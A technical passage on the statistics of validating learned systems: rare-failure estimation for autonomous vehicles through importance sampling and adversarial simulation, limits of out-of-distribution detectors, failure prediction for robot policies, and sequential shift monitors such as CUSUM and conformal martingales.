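Here np is the expected number of failures, so a relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures. At one failure per million runs, observing that many takes about 100 million runs.

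If the tester runs only foggy scenarios, one run in 100 fails, so it takes about 10,000 runs to see 100 failures. Multiplying the failure rate in fog by 0.0001, the share of fog in real use, gives the overall rate with 10,000 times fewer runs than sampling scenarios at random from real use.

In general, let P(x) be the probability of scenario x in real use and q(x) its probability in the test. Let f(x) be 1 if the system fails in x and 0 if it doesn't. Then

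p = Σ P(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) × [P(x)/q(x)] × f(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the test scenarios, with each failure weighted by P(x)/q(x). In the fog example, every weight is 0.0001.

Any error in P causes a proportional error in the estimated failure rate. If fog is ten times as common as the tester assumed, the true failure rate is ten in a million, but the tester reports one in a million with an apparent error of 10%. More simulated runs will not reveal the mistake. The frequency of fog is much easier to measure than the failure rate. By the same formula, 100 foggy scenarios among about a million ordinary ones determine it to within 10%, and weather records may supply them without any driving. The frequency with which a child runs out from behind a parked van in fog is much harder to measure.

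Testing only in fog also relied on the system never failing in clear weather, because the formula requires q(x) to be above zero wherever the system can fail. Suppose the system also fails in clear weather in one in every million scenarios overall. The true failure rate is then two in a million, but the fog tests still give an estimate of one in a million.

Adding 10,000 clear runs satisfies the requirement but hardly helps. In 99 out of 100 test campaigns, no failure occurs in clear weather and the estimate stays near one in a million. In the other, one failure with a weight of about 2 raises the estimate to about 100 in a million. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many campaigns is correct, but in nearly every campaign it is about half the true rate. By the zero-failure bound, 10,000 clear-weather runs without a failure rule out only clear-weather failure rates above about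 three in 10,000. Tests in fog quickly show how the system performs in fog, but a claim about the overall rate also needs evidence about the other 99.99% of use.

### Learning where the danger is

Many dangerous situations are combinations of ordinary movements that engineers would not think to list. Adaptive stress testing uses a learning algorithm to search for them, and Koren, Alsaif and colleagues applied it to autonomous vehicles in 2018. In a simulator, the algorithm controls things such as pedestrians' movements and sensor noise. It receives a reward if the vehicle fails and a penalty for each unlikely event the algorithm chooses.

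The usual penalty is −log P, where P is the probability of the move. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the sequence with the smallest total penalty is also the most probable one. The search therefore favours likely sequences that end in failure over implausible ones, such as a pedestrian sprinting sideways into a parked car. This gives engineers a plausible failure to study but not a failure rate, because the most likely sequence may account for only a small part of the total probability of failure.

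Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) estimated a crash rate by combining a learned adversary with importance sampling in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. In their simulation, the cars around the one being tested normally drive as people do in recorded data. At dangerous moments, a neural network sets the probability that the car posing the greatest threat makes a hostile move, such as a sudden cut-in. If human drivers would cut in once in 10,000 such moments and the simulated car does so once in ten, a resulting crash gets a weight of 0.001 in the estimate.

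The weights multiply over a journey, so if the network altered many cars every tenth of a second, a few crashes would have enormous weights, most would have weights near zero, and the estimate would be useless. Feng and colleagues avoid this by altering one car at a time and only at critical moments. They train the network with a reward that penalises crashes with large weights, because these add most to the variance.

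Training the network was difficult because almost nothing dangerous happens in ordinary traffic. In a simpler task, a network controlled the eight cars nearest the tested vehicle and received a reward for each crash. It learned nothing useful with the standard method. Feng and colleagues then deleted every time step without danger from the training data, 99.3% of the total, and joined the rest. The network then learned to cause crashes, including one in which three cars surrounded the vehicle.

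For 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway, the learned environment reduced the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate from 190 million to an average of 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer, for a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 30%. Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent as in normal traffic, but they had unequal weights, so reaching that precision took about 290 crashes instead of the roughly 30 needed in ordinary sampling. As a check, Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million ordinary simulated drives, and the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the test.

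The researchers then put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. The estimates reached the target after about 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. Ordinary sampling would have needed over 20 million tests on each. The most quoted speed-up, a factor of about 100,000, comes from these experiments.

The agreement in simulation is good evidence that the method works, but it checks the method only against simulated traffic. Feng and colleagues likewise use "unbiased" to mean that the estimate has the same average as one from their model of normal driving. When they trained the network on data from its own current behaviour instead of a fixed policy, the resulting environment underestimated the crash rate, and a developer without 234 million ordinary runs to compare with might not have noticed.

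### Newer simulators

Later work has concentrated on making the simulated traffic more realistic and varied. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source simulator that lets engineers add hazards one by one. Each hazard has a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. For instance, a driver who comes within 20 metres of a car that is at least 5 metres per second slower may fail to brake. The simulator can also add roadworks, lane closures and bad weather.

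In the second part of their assessment, Liu and colleagues used TeraSim to look for unknown failures and estimate a crash rate. To make simulated human drivers crash as real ones do, they gave each driver a small chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle for a while. They then adjusted how often these errors occurred until the mix of crash types resembled the real one. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records.

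That match is less impressive than it looks, because the adjustment was meant to make the simulated crashes fit real crash statistics. It also concerns crashes between human drivers. People may behave differently around a driverless car, and a driverless car may crash for reasons that no human would.

Autoware crashed about 3,010 times per million miles, roughly a thousand times the human rate. The test also showed that Autoware could not get through certain roundabouts and stopped unexpectedly, a fault the team had not anticipated. Liu and colleagues reported it to the developers, who fixed it. The method clearly worked for finding faults, but the result is weak evidence that it can measure rare failures. Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, so 10,000 miles of ordinary simulation would have produced some 30 crashes. A harder test would be to predict the crash rate of a fleet such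 as Waymo's and compare the prediction with the fleet's record on the road.

Other researchers generate dangerous scenes directly. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) lists methods that steer other road users towards a collision, generative models guided towards danger, and language models that write the collision paths. All of these can find faults, but they can help estimate a failure rate only if someone can also work out how probable each scene is in real traffic, because that probability determines how much the scene counts towards the rate.

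### Scenarios or miles?

Testing also reduces the failure rate if engineers fix the faults they find. Zhao and colleagues (2025) compare how much two kinds of testing reduce it. Scenario-based testing divides the operational design domain into types of scenario and tests each type, while mile-based testing tests the system in whatever situations it encounters.

Suppose that a system has one fault, which causes failure in a fraction q of scenarios in real use. The chance that t random scenarios all miss it is (1 − q)ᵗ. If engineers remove the fault whenever they find it, the expected failure rate after mile-based testing is

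q × (1 − q)ᵗ

For scenario-based testing, let dᵢ be the chance that one test of type i reveals the fault and tᵢ the number of such tests. The expected rate is then

q × (1 − d₁)^t₁ × (1 − d₂)^t₂ × … × (1 − dₙ)^tₙ

If the fault shows up equally often in every type, so that each dᵢ equals the same d, scenario-based testing does better only when d is greater than q, meaning that the chosen tests trigger the fault more often than ordinary driving does.

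If the fault lies within a single type, which method works better depends on how common that type is in real use. Scenario-based testing with an equal number of tests for each of n types spends 1/n of its tests on the faulty one. It works better if that type makes up much less than 1/n of real use, because mile-based testing would rarely reach it, while mile-based testing works better if the type makes up much more than 1/n.

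An invented example with two faults shows how large the difference can be. There are 100 types of scenario and 10,000 tests.

| | Fault in fog | Fault when merging |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real use | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5 |
| Chance of failure in that type | 1% | 0.1% |
| Failures per million scenarios | 1 | 200 |
| Chance that mile-based testing finds it | 1% | 86% |
| Chance that scenario-based testing finds it | 63% | 10% |

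Mile-based testing removes about 173 failures per million scenarios on average, and scenario-based testing removes only about 20, because nearly all the risk comes from merging. Scenario-based testing is still far better at finding the fault in fog.

This is also why finding more bugs may not lower the risk much. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems by E. Adams, who found that over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which would cause a failure once in 5,000 years of operation on average. Fixing one bug that causes a failure every five years reduces the failure rate as much as fixing a thousand 5,000-year bugs. Rare bugs still matter if they can kill people or if the fleet is large, since each 5,000-year bug would cause about two failures a year across 10,000 machines.

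The comparison assumes that a repair removes the whole fault and introduces no new one, which is doubtful for a learned component. Engineers usually repair such a component by retraining it, which can change its behaviour on any input. The accuracy of Faddi's network sometimes fell during retraining. A developer who retrains a network to handle fog therefore needs to check merging again.

Software engineers have long distinguished testing to find faults from testing to assess reliability. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) write in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* that existing methods for testing neural networks on realistic inputs aimed to find as many errors as possible. Their own method assesses reliability by estimating how often a classifier errs near different inputs and weighting the results by the operational profile.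 A developer can use scenario tests in the same way by weighting each type of scenario by its share of real use, but this again requires knowing that share.

### Does the simulator match the road?

A failure rate from simulation also applies to the road only if the system fails about as often in both. Zhao and colleagues propose testing whether the two rates differ by less than a chosen amount, at a chosen confidence level. In their invented example, a car has 17 near-misses in 500 scenarios on the road (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated scenarios (2.25%). The tester wants 95% confidence that the difference is under 2 percentage points.

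The observed difference is 1.15 points, with a standard error of

√(0.034 × 0.966/500 + 0.0225 × 0.9775/2,000) ≈ 0.0088

or 0.88 points. A normal distribution with these values puts 83% of the probability within 2 points of zero, so the simulator fails the test. It might still be accurate, as a difference of 1.3 standard errors could easily be chance. Doubling the simulated runs raises the figure only to 91%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 road scenarios.

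In the example, engineers then improve the simulator. It produces 58 near-misses in 2,000 runs, or 2.9%, and narrowly passes. The tester runs 50,000 scenarios in the improved simulator and gets a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.7% to 3.0%.

That interval is for the simulator, and the test allowed the rate on the road to be up to 2 points higher or lower, so the road rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 4.8%. The 500 road scenarios already gave a range of about 1.8% to 5.0%, so the 50,000 simulated ones added very little. The tester would have to set a tighter limit on the gap to gain much from them, and showing that the simulator meets that limit would take many more road scenarios.

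The comparison is even less informative for rare failures. If a car fails in one scenario per million, 500 road scenarios will almost certainly contain no failures, and a simulator in which the car never fails will match them. Zhao and colleagues recognise this and say that trust in a simulator must also come from evidence about its physical models and the quality of its development. They leave combining such evidence with test results in a formal argument to future work. They also note that matching rates can hide different failures. For example, the near-misses might happen at junctions in the simulator but at pedestrian crossings on the road.

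### Causes that the simulator leaves out

A simulator can produce only the conditions its builders described. For any other condition, q(x) is zero, and no weight can correct for that. Feng and colleagues mention a scheme that divides a driving scene into six layers, and say their own environment mainly varies two, road geometry and moving objects. The other layers include weather, road signs and temporary changes such as roadworks. Liu and colleagues tested Autoware only by day and in sunny or cloudy weather, so their crash rate does not cover fog or darkness.

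TeraSim can vary more, but someone has to write each hazard's trigger and behaviour, so the unknown failures it finds are mostly new combinations of known elements. Autoware's trouble with roundabouts was one of these failures. The simulation contained roundabouts and traffic, but nobody had predicted what Autoware would do. A simulation won't include a lorry carrying working traffic lights unless someone has thought of it.

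Ingenuity's simulated flights varied the surface texture, but a thousand times as many flights over the same range of textures would have added no information about ground with less texture than any in that range.

Road data can show roughly how much is still missing. If engineers sort the hazards a fleet meets by kind, they can estimate the chance that the next one will be of a new kind, using a formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of hazards recorded. If 10,000 recorded hazards include 50 kinds that occurred only once, the next hazard has about a 1 in 200 chance of being new, provided the fleet keeps driving in the same conditions. Applied to a simulator's log, the formula estimates only the chance that the next hazard will be a programmed kind that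 has not yet appeared.

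## Can a system recognise an input unlike its training data?

Some hazards will stay undiscovered until a fleet meets them in use. A vehicle that meets one could still avoid harm by slowing down or stopping if it recognised that its camera image was unlike its training data. Such an image is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, which is an input from a different distribution than the training data.

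An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector calculates a score for each input and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers can set the threshold without any OOD examples, for instance so that 5% of ordinary inputs trigger an alarm. Most research has gone into finding better scores.

### Four common scores

Suppose that a network sorts images into cats, dogs and trucks. It first turns the image into a long list of numbers, its features, and then combines these into one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

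pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the largest probability the classifier assigns to any class. If this score is low, the detector treats the input as unfamiliar.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 10, 4 and 3 give the top class a probability of 99.7%, and so do logits of 3, −3 and −4. The energy score also takes account of their overall size:

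E(x) = −log Σ exp(zⱼ)

This gives about −10 in the first case and −3 in the second. Familiar inputs tend to produce at least one large logit, so a higher energy suggests an unfamiliar input.

Mahalanobis distance uses the features instead. Engineers calculate the average feature list μ for each class in the training data, and a covariance matrix S, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. For an input with features e, the score is the smallest value over all classes of

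(e − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (e − μ)

If the features are uncorrelated, this means measuring each difference in standard deviations, squaring it and adding up the results. A difference of 5 adds 25 to the score if the feature's standard deviation is 1, but only 0.25 if it is 10.

An ensemble is a group of networks that engineers train separately for the same task, and its score is the networks' disagreement. Let H be the entropy of a prediction, which is 0 if the prediction is certain and 1 bit if it is an even choice between two classes. Then

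disagreement = H(average prediction) − average H of the single predictions

If two networks both give 50% to cat and 50% to dog, perhaps because the image is blurred, their average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and so does each network's own prediction. The disagreement is the difference between these entropies, so it is zero. If one network is certain of a cat and the other of a dog, the average prediction still has an entropy of 1 bit, but each network's own prediction has zero entropy, so the disagreement is 1 bit.

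### Rare inputs and false alarms

A detector's true positive rate is the share of OOD inputs it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs it flags. A more sensitive threshold raises both. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. The AUROC is also the probability that the detector scores a random OOD input as more unusual than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

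None of these figures shows how many alarms are correct, because that depends on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose that one camera frame in 10,000 is OOD and that the detector catches 95% of them, with a false positive rate of 5%. A million frames then contain 100 OOD frames, of which it catches 95, and 999,900 ordinary ones, of which 49,995 set off the alarm. The share of correct alarms is

95 / (95 + 49,995) ≈ 0.2%

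At ten frames a second, there is a false alarm about every two seconds on average. Successive frames look alike, so in practice the false alarms would come in bursts. (Combining evidence from many frames can help, but it also takes time.)

Engineers can make the threshold stricter, but the detector then misses more OOD frames. If the scores of ordinary and OOD frames follow normal distributions with the same spread, the detector in the example has an AUROC of 0.99, which looks excellent. But if engineers allow only one false alarm per 10,000 frames, it catches just a third of the OOD frames, and only a quarter of its alarms are correct. At ten frames a second, it still raises a false alarm about every 17 minutes.

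Benchmarks often report FPR@95, the share of OOD inputs that a detector misses when 5% of ordinary inputs set off the alarm. The name is confusing because it treats ordinary inputs as the positive class, so here we call it the miss rate at 5% false alarms. The detector in the example has a miss rate of 5%, but real detectors usually do much worse. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives results for the energy score on a network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Averaged over four OOD test sets, the AUROC was 0.88, but the miss rate was 57%.

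### What the scores measure

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better formulas will not solve the problem. A detector should establish whether an input came from a different distribution, but logit-based scores measure how uncertain the network is about which known class to choose, and Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the input's features are. Either can be a clue to the input's origin, but the network learned only to tell the known classes apart, so a new kind of object may not look unusual.

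In their simplest test, the researchers trained a small network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified new pictures of these with 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. A network doesn't need any feature that distinguishes cats from dogs to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck.

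A task with three classes is an extreme case, so Li and colleagues also studied networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. To find out how much of the problem lay in the features themselves, they trained an "oracle" classifier for each OOD test set on the features of both ordinary and OOD images, information that no real detector has. They treat the oracle's errors as a limit on what any feature-based method could achieve. On the harder test sets, the oracle still could not separate the two groups cleanly.

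The limit is not strict, because the oracle is a linear classifier and can only separate the features with a flat boundary, while Mahalanobis distance gives a curved one. Li and colleagues call the oracle a proxy for the best possible result. Still, a detector built without any OOD examples is very unlikely to beat a classifier trained on thousands of them.

Real detectors did much worse than the oracle, partly because they gave weight to irrelevant features. When the researchers used the OOD images to pick the most useful combinations of features, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best combinations for one test set made detection worse on others. An engineer who doesn't know what the new inputs will look like can't pick the best combinations in advance.

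Logits can also show uncertainty about inputs from the network's own distribution. Many ImageNet photographs, for example, show several objects and so have more than one correct label. Scores that use logits separated these photographs from truly OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, a network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks with high confidence. Across 14 networks and three OOD test sets, the maximum softmax probability missed an average of 66.5% of OOD inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate. At those rates, if one frame in 10,000 were OOD, about one alarm in 1,500 would be correct.

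### Ensembles, outliers and larger models

Li and colleagues expect ensembles to fail for a similar reason. An ensemble's members disagree more when the training data leave more doubt about which model is right. As the data grow, the members should converge on the same model and stop disagreeing, even though OOD inputs will still exist. The supporting experiment tested a related method rather than an ensemble. This method places a probability distribution over the parameters of a network's last layer. With more training data, the distribution narrowed and detection got worse, until it was close to that of a single ordinary network.

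This is weaker evidence against ensembles of whole networks, because large networks with very different parameters can fit the same data equally well and may keep disagreeing about unfamiliar inputs however much ordinary data they are trained on. But the evidence does show that disagreement can't be trusted to reveal every out-of-distribution input, since networks trained on the same data may share a mistake.

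Outlier exposure adds out-of-distribution images to the training data and trains the network to give every class the same probability on them. In Li and colleagues' test, this improved detection on most sets of new objects. It didn't help with handwritten digits, probably because they looked too different from the outliers used in training. It also cut accuracy by over 10% on images that showed familiar objects under changed conditions, such as added noise. A driving system trained this way might get better at noticing strange objects but worse at recognising pedestrians in the rain.

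Developers can also add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of other things. It recognised bottles and cans as other things but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Larger models are better at detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) images. In a comparison of 54 networks, those with higher accuracy on ImageNet generally did better. But one of the largest that Li and colleagues tested, trained on internet-scale data, still missed 45% of the images in ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. That was at a 5% false-alarm rate, with the best of four logit-based scores. Some of the progress is also misleading, because several of the best networks had first trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD comes,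 so the test objects weren't new to them.

Modelling the inputs themselves and flagging improbable ones can also go wrong, as Li and colleagues show with an invented example. If a data set covers 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat, a model that learns how common each breed is may rate any given dog as 100 times less probable than any given cat. Dogs would then look suspicious, although they are ordinary in that data set.

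Recent benchmarks suggest that detectors can do fairly well on some kinds of OOD image and badly on others. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tested 21 detectors on several networks, and every combination missed at least 64.4% of OOD images at a 5% false-alarm rate. The network that did best on other OOD test sets missed 21.2% of their images on average but 65.0% of the new benchmark's images. The same work suggests that older results were too pessimistic, because cleaning 11 popular test sets reduced the average miss rate from 22.6% to 12.2%. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) notes that even images very far from the training data can be hard for some detectors.

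### Will the robot fail at its task?

The network that couldn't distinguish dogs from cats might do no harm in a car that brakes for both. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) argue that roboticists should ask whether the whole system is about to perform badly. They imagine a delivery drone whose camera network misses objects that were not in its training data. Missing a distant bird of an unfamiliar species is unlikely to cause a crash, but missing a nearby tree could. An OOD detector that uses only the image can't determine how much each mistake matters, because that depends on the drone's speed, position and other sensors.

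*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) repeats an example from earlier research in which a robot learns to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. The robot should work normally under a black ceiling, but neural networks often become very uncertain there. An alarm would correctly report a shift but would be useless. A shift detector can also miss a failure, because a learned component can fail on a rare input from its own training distribution, where there is no shift to detect.

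Predicting failure at the task avoids some of these problems. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, tried it on robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They used two such models, with 0.9 billion and 3.6 billion parameters, on six real tasks such as stacking blocks, with roughly 80 attempts per policy. Their method combines two signals and needs no examples of failure:

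- Feature distance is the Mahalanobis distance between the model's current features and those from its training data.
- Plan consistency compares successive plans. The model plans a series of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again, so the plans overlap. The score is the average difference between the overlapping parts, divided by the robot's speed and smoothed over time. A robot that keeps changing its mind about where to move its hand is probably in trouble.

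The method raises an alarm if either signal passes its threshold. It added 1 to 3 milliseconds to each planning step, while the other methods compared were too slow to run in real time.

The researchers measured the area under the curve of precision against recall, where precision is the share of alarms that are correct and recall is the share of failures caught. A perfect predictor scores 1. For the smaller model, the combined method scored between 0.86 and 1.00 on the six tasks. The larger model's failures were harder to predict:

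| Task (larger model) | Feature distance | Plan consistency | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Drawer | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Cups | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Kitchen | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Stack T | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Mixer | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

Seligmann and colleagues conclude that only the combination of plan consistency and feature distance is reliable across tasks. The table supports this less clearly than one would expect, since plan consistency alone averages 0.83 and the combination averages 0.77. The combination scores lower because false alarms from feature distance reduce its precision. The stronger reason to add feature distance is that it often gives an earlier warning. The combination beat plan consistency on four of the six tasks on a measure that also rewards early alarms.

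Seligmann and colleagues' method can miss a robot that fails confidently, for example by stopping halfway or ignoring the instruction, because the robot's features and plans may both look normal. They say the method offers no formal guarantee and that robots working near people can't rely on it alone for safety. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks both task progress and the consistency of actions, which should help with a robot that has stopped.

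The base-rate problem also recurs once a robot becomes reliable. The robots here failed often enough for precision to be measured in about 80 attempts. If a robot failed once in 10,000 attempts, a predictor with the same true and false positive rates would raise mostly false alarms.

### What a detector adds to a safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Hodge and colleagues reviewed how OOD detection could support a safety case at each stage of development. During data collection, it can reveal gaps in coverage or wrongly labelled images, and during testing, it can locate regions where the model's predictions are uncertain. In operation, it can warn that an assumption of the safety case may no longer hold.

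An out-of-distribution (OOD) alarm can have several causes, and the OOD score alone does not distinguish them. For a traffic-sign reader designed for European roads, a Chinese sign lies outside the operational design domain, so the vehicle is somewhere it was never meant to be. A rare European sign may have had too few training images, in which case developers need to collect more data. The model may also have failed to learn a sign because of how developers trained it, in which case they need to change the training.

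Hodge and colleagues want developers to set measurable requirements, such as a maximum false positive rate at a given true positive rate, instead of asking for a "robust" detector. They also criticise researchers who treat "out-of-distribution" as a synonym for "unsafe", or a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. Misses usually matter more than false alarms in a safety-critical system, but too many false alarms slow the system down and make operators distrust it. Detectors must also be fast, but very few of the reviewed papers report running times, let alone worst-case times.

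The earlier robotaxi example shows how large the benefit can be. Untested snow on one trip in 10,000 had weakened the bound on the car's failure rate from one in a million to about one in 10,000. Suppose that a detector recognises 95% of snowy trips and that the car then always stops safely. Only 5% of the snowy trips remain unprotected, so the bound becomes

0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.05 = 0.000006

or six in a million, nearly 17 times better. By the zero-failure bound, it would take 59 snowy trips without a miss to support the figure of 95%. That is a modest amount of testing, and it doesn't require the car to be able to drive in snow.

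Engineers cannot test the detector on a condition that nobody has thought of. Its performance on snow or on a benchmark is a poor substitute for such a test, since the best network in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* missed about a fifth of OOD images on one test set and two-thirds on another. The only catch rate that engineers can guarantee for such a condition is zero, which puts the bound back at one in 10,000.

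## How quickly can a monitor detect that conditions have changed?

A detector that scores one input at a time would miss the shift in the rain example. When heavy rain rises from 1% of scenes to 20%, each rainy image still looks like images in the training data, so none is out of distribution. The change appears only across many inputs, when about 20 of 100 scenes have heavy rain instead of the expected one.

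Averaging many scores also makes a small change detectable. Suppose dirt on a lens raises the OOD scores of camera images by half a standard deviation on average. A single score that high is unremarkable. But the average of 100 independent scores has a standard error of a tenth of a standard deviation, so the dirt moves that average by five standard errors.

A runtime monitor watches the system in operation and signals when a stated condition no longer holds, in this case that inputs still come from the same distribution as some reference data. An ordinary statistical test makes a poor monitor because its error rate assumes a single test on a sample of fixed size. One test at the 5% level has a 5% probability of a false alarm, but repeating it on all the data so far at ten equally spaced points raises the probability of at least one false alarm to about 19%. With further tests, that probability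 approaches 100%, because random variation will eventually carry the running average past any fixed number of standard errors.

### Cumulative-sum charts

Industrial quality control has long had a method for streams. In the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, an inspector subtracts the normal average from each reading and divides by the standard deviation to get x. The inspector then keeps a running sum:

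Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k, usually half the shift that the inspector wants to catch, pulls the sum down in normal operation. Because the sum can't fall below zero, a long quiet period does not delay the response to a later shift.

With k = 0.5, h = 5 and normally distributed readings, a standard approximation gives one false alarm per 940 readings on average and a delay of about 10 readings after a shift of one standard deviation. Doubling h to 10 increases the average gap between false alarms to about 141,000 readings but only doubles the delay, to about 20.

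The classical theory generally assumes that the distributions before and after the shift are known, as Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) note in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*. Engineers rarely know either distribution for scores from a neural network.

### Betting against a uniform distribution

A conformal test martingale, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, needs only the ranks of the scores. It works in four steps:

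1. Give each input a score for how unusual it is, such as one of the OOD scores described earlier.
2. Rank the new score against n reference scores to get a p-value: p = (number of higher scores + u × number of equal scores) / (n + 1). The equal scores include the new one itself, and u is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 9 of 999 reference scores are higher, p lies between 0.009 and 0.01. The new score then joins the reference data.
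3. Bet on the p-value. If the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. An imaginary bettor therefore chooses a payout, before seeing p, that averages 1 over uniform p-values. One such payout is 0.5/√p, which pays 5 at p = 0.01, 1 at p = 0.25 and 0.5 at p = 1.
4. Multiply the payouts, starting from a wealth of 1, and raise an alarm when wealth reaches 1/α.

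For α = 0.01, the threshold is 100. Three consecutive p-values of 0.01 each multiply wealth by 5, raising it from 1 to 125 and setting off the alarm.

The false-alarm guarantee comes from Ville's inequality. For a fair game that starts with a wealth of 1 and never goes negative,

P(wealth ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

In a fair game, a bettor who starts with 1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, because otherwise they could stop there and expect to finish with more than 1. So with α = 0.01, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs and however often anyone looks at it.

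The guarantee holds only while ordinary inputs are exchangeable. Successive camera frames violate this condition because each resembles the last. A monitor whose reference data came from the afternoon may also well raise an alarm at dusk. Engineers can reduce the problem by sampling scenes far apart in time and collecting reference data at all hours.

### Two limits on false alarms

Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. This is a much stronger guarantee than that of CUSUM charts, which guarantee a minimum average run length (the average number of ordinary inputs before a false alarm). *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) points out that a monitor with the stronger guarantee has an infinite average run length, whereas one with a finite average run length will certainly raise a false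 alarm eventually. A monitor with a long average run length can also raise false alarms early. For example, one that raises a false alarm immediately half the time, and otherwise after 20,000 inputs, has an average run length of 10,000.

How much each limit delays detection depends on when the shift comes. The example with three p-values assumed a shift at the start. On ordinary inputs, 0.5/√p averages 1, but its logarithm averages −0.19, so wealth typically shrinks and only rare large wins keep the average at 1. After 1,000 ordinary inputs, typical wealth is about e⁻¹⁹³, and it then takes 123 p-values of 0.01 to reach 100. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that the standard martingale's detection delay can grow in proportion to the time before the shift.

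The remedy is to start a new bettor at every input, so that one starts just after the shift. If each has a full stake of 1 and the alarm sounds when any bettor's wealth reaches c, the average run length is at least c. This is a CUSUM chart built from bets. If the bettors instead share a single stake of 1, with the kth getting 1/(k(k + 1)) of it, Ville's inequality applies to their total wealth. The table shows how many p-values of 0.01 each arrangement needs to raise the alarm after the shift.

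| Arrangement | Shift after 1,000 inputs | Shift after 1,000,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One bettor from the start, at most 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm | 123 | about 120,000 |
| Shared stake, at most 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm | 12 | 21 |
| Full stake each, average run length of at least 20,000 | 7 | 7 |

With a shared stake, the delay grows only with the logarithm of the time before the shift. Liu, Prinster and Orabona prove that no monitor that limits its probability of ever raising a false alarm can avoid this growth. With full stakes, the delay grows with the logarithm of the required run length between false alarms. At ten inputs a second, a run of 20,000 lasts 33 minutes. Requiring an average of one false alarm a year instead would raise the delay of 7 in the table only to 13.

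More generally, a bettor who starts at the shift needs about ln(c)/D inputs to reach a wealth of c. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one, which equals the average logarithm of the best possible payout on a post-shift input. A slight shift has a small D and takes a long time to detect under either limit.

### When the reference data absorb the shift

The standard martingale adds every new score to its reference data, so after a shift, later scores gradually stop looking unusual. Suppose there are 100 reference scores and every post-shift score is higher than all of them. The first post-shift score gets a p-value below 0.01. Once 100 post-shift scores have been added, they make up half the reference data, and new p-values spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. When they make up more than about two-thirds, multiplying wealth by 0.5/√p typically reduces it.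 A shift this large would set off the alarm long before then, but a slight one might never set it off.

Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, keep the reference data fixed instead. The difficulty is that any accident in the reference sample then affects every p-value. If the 100 reference scores happen to be low, ordinary inputs will keep ranking high, and the bettor can get rich without any shift. Shaer and colleagues therefore charge a penalty on each bet, which Liu, Prinster and Orabona compare to a tax. A bet gains only if the p-value differs from 1/2, in the direction of the bet, by more than the possible error in the reference sample. A standard formula for that error is

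ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

where δ is the accepted chance that the error is larger. With δ = 5%, ε is 0.04 for 1,000 reference scores but 0.30 for 20. No p-value can differ from 1/2 by more than 0.5, so with 20 reference scores the tax takes most of any winnings.

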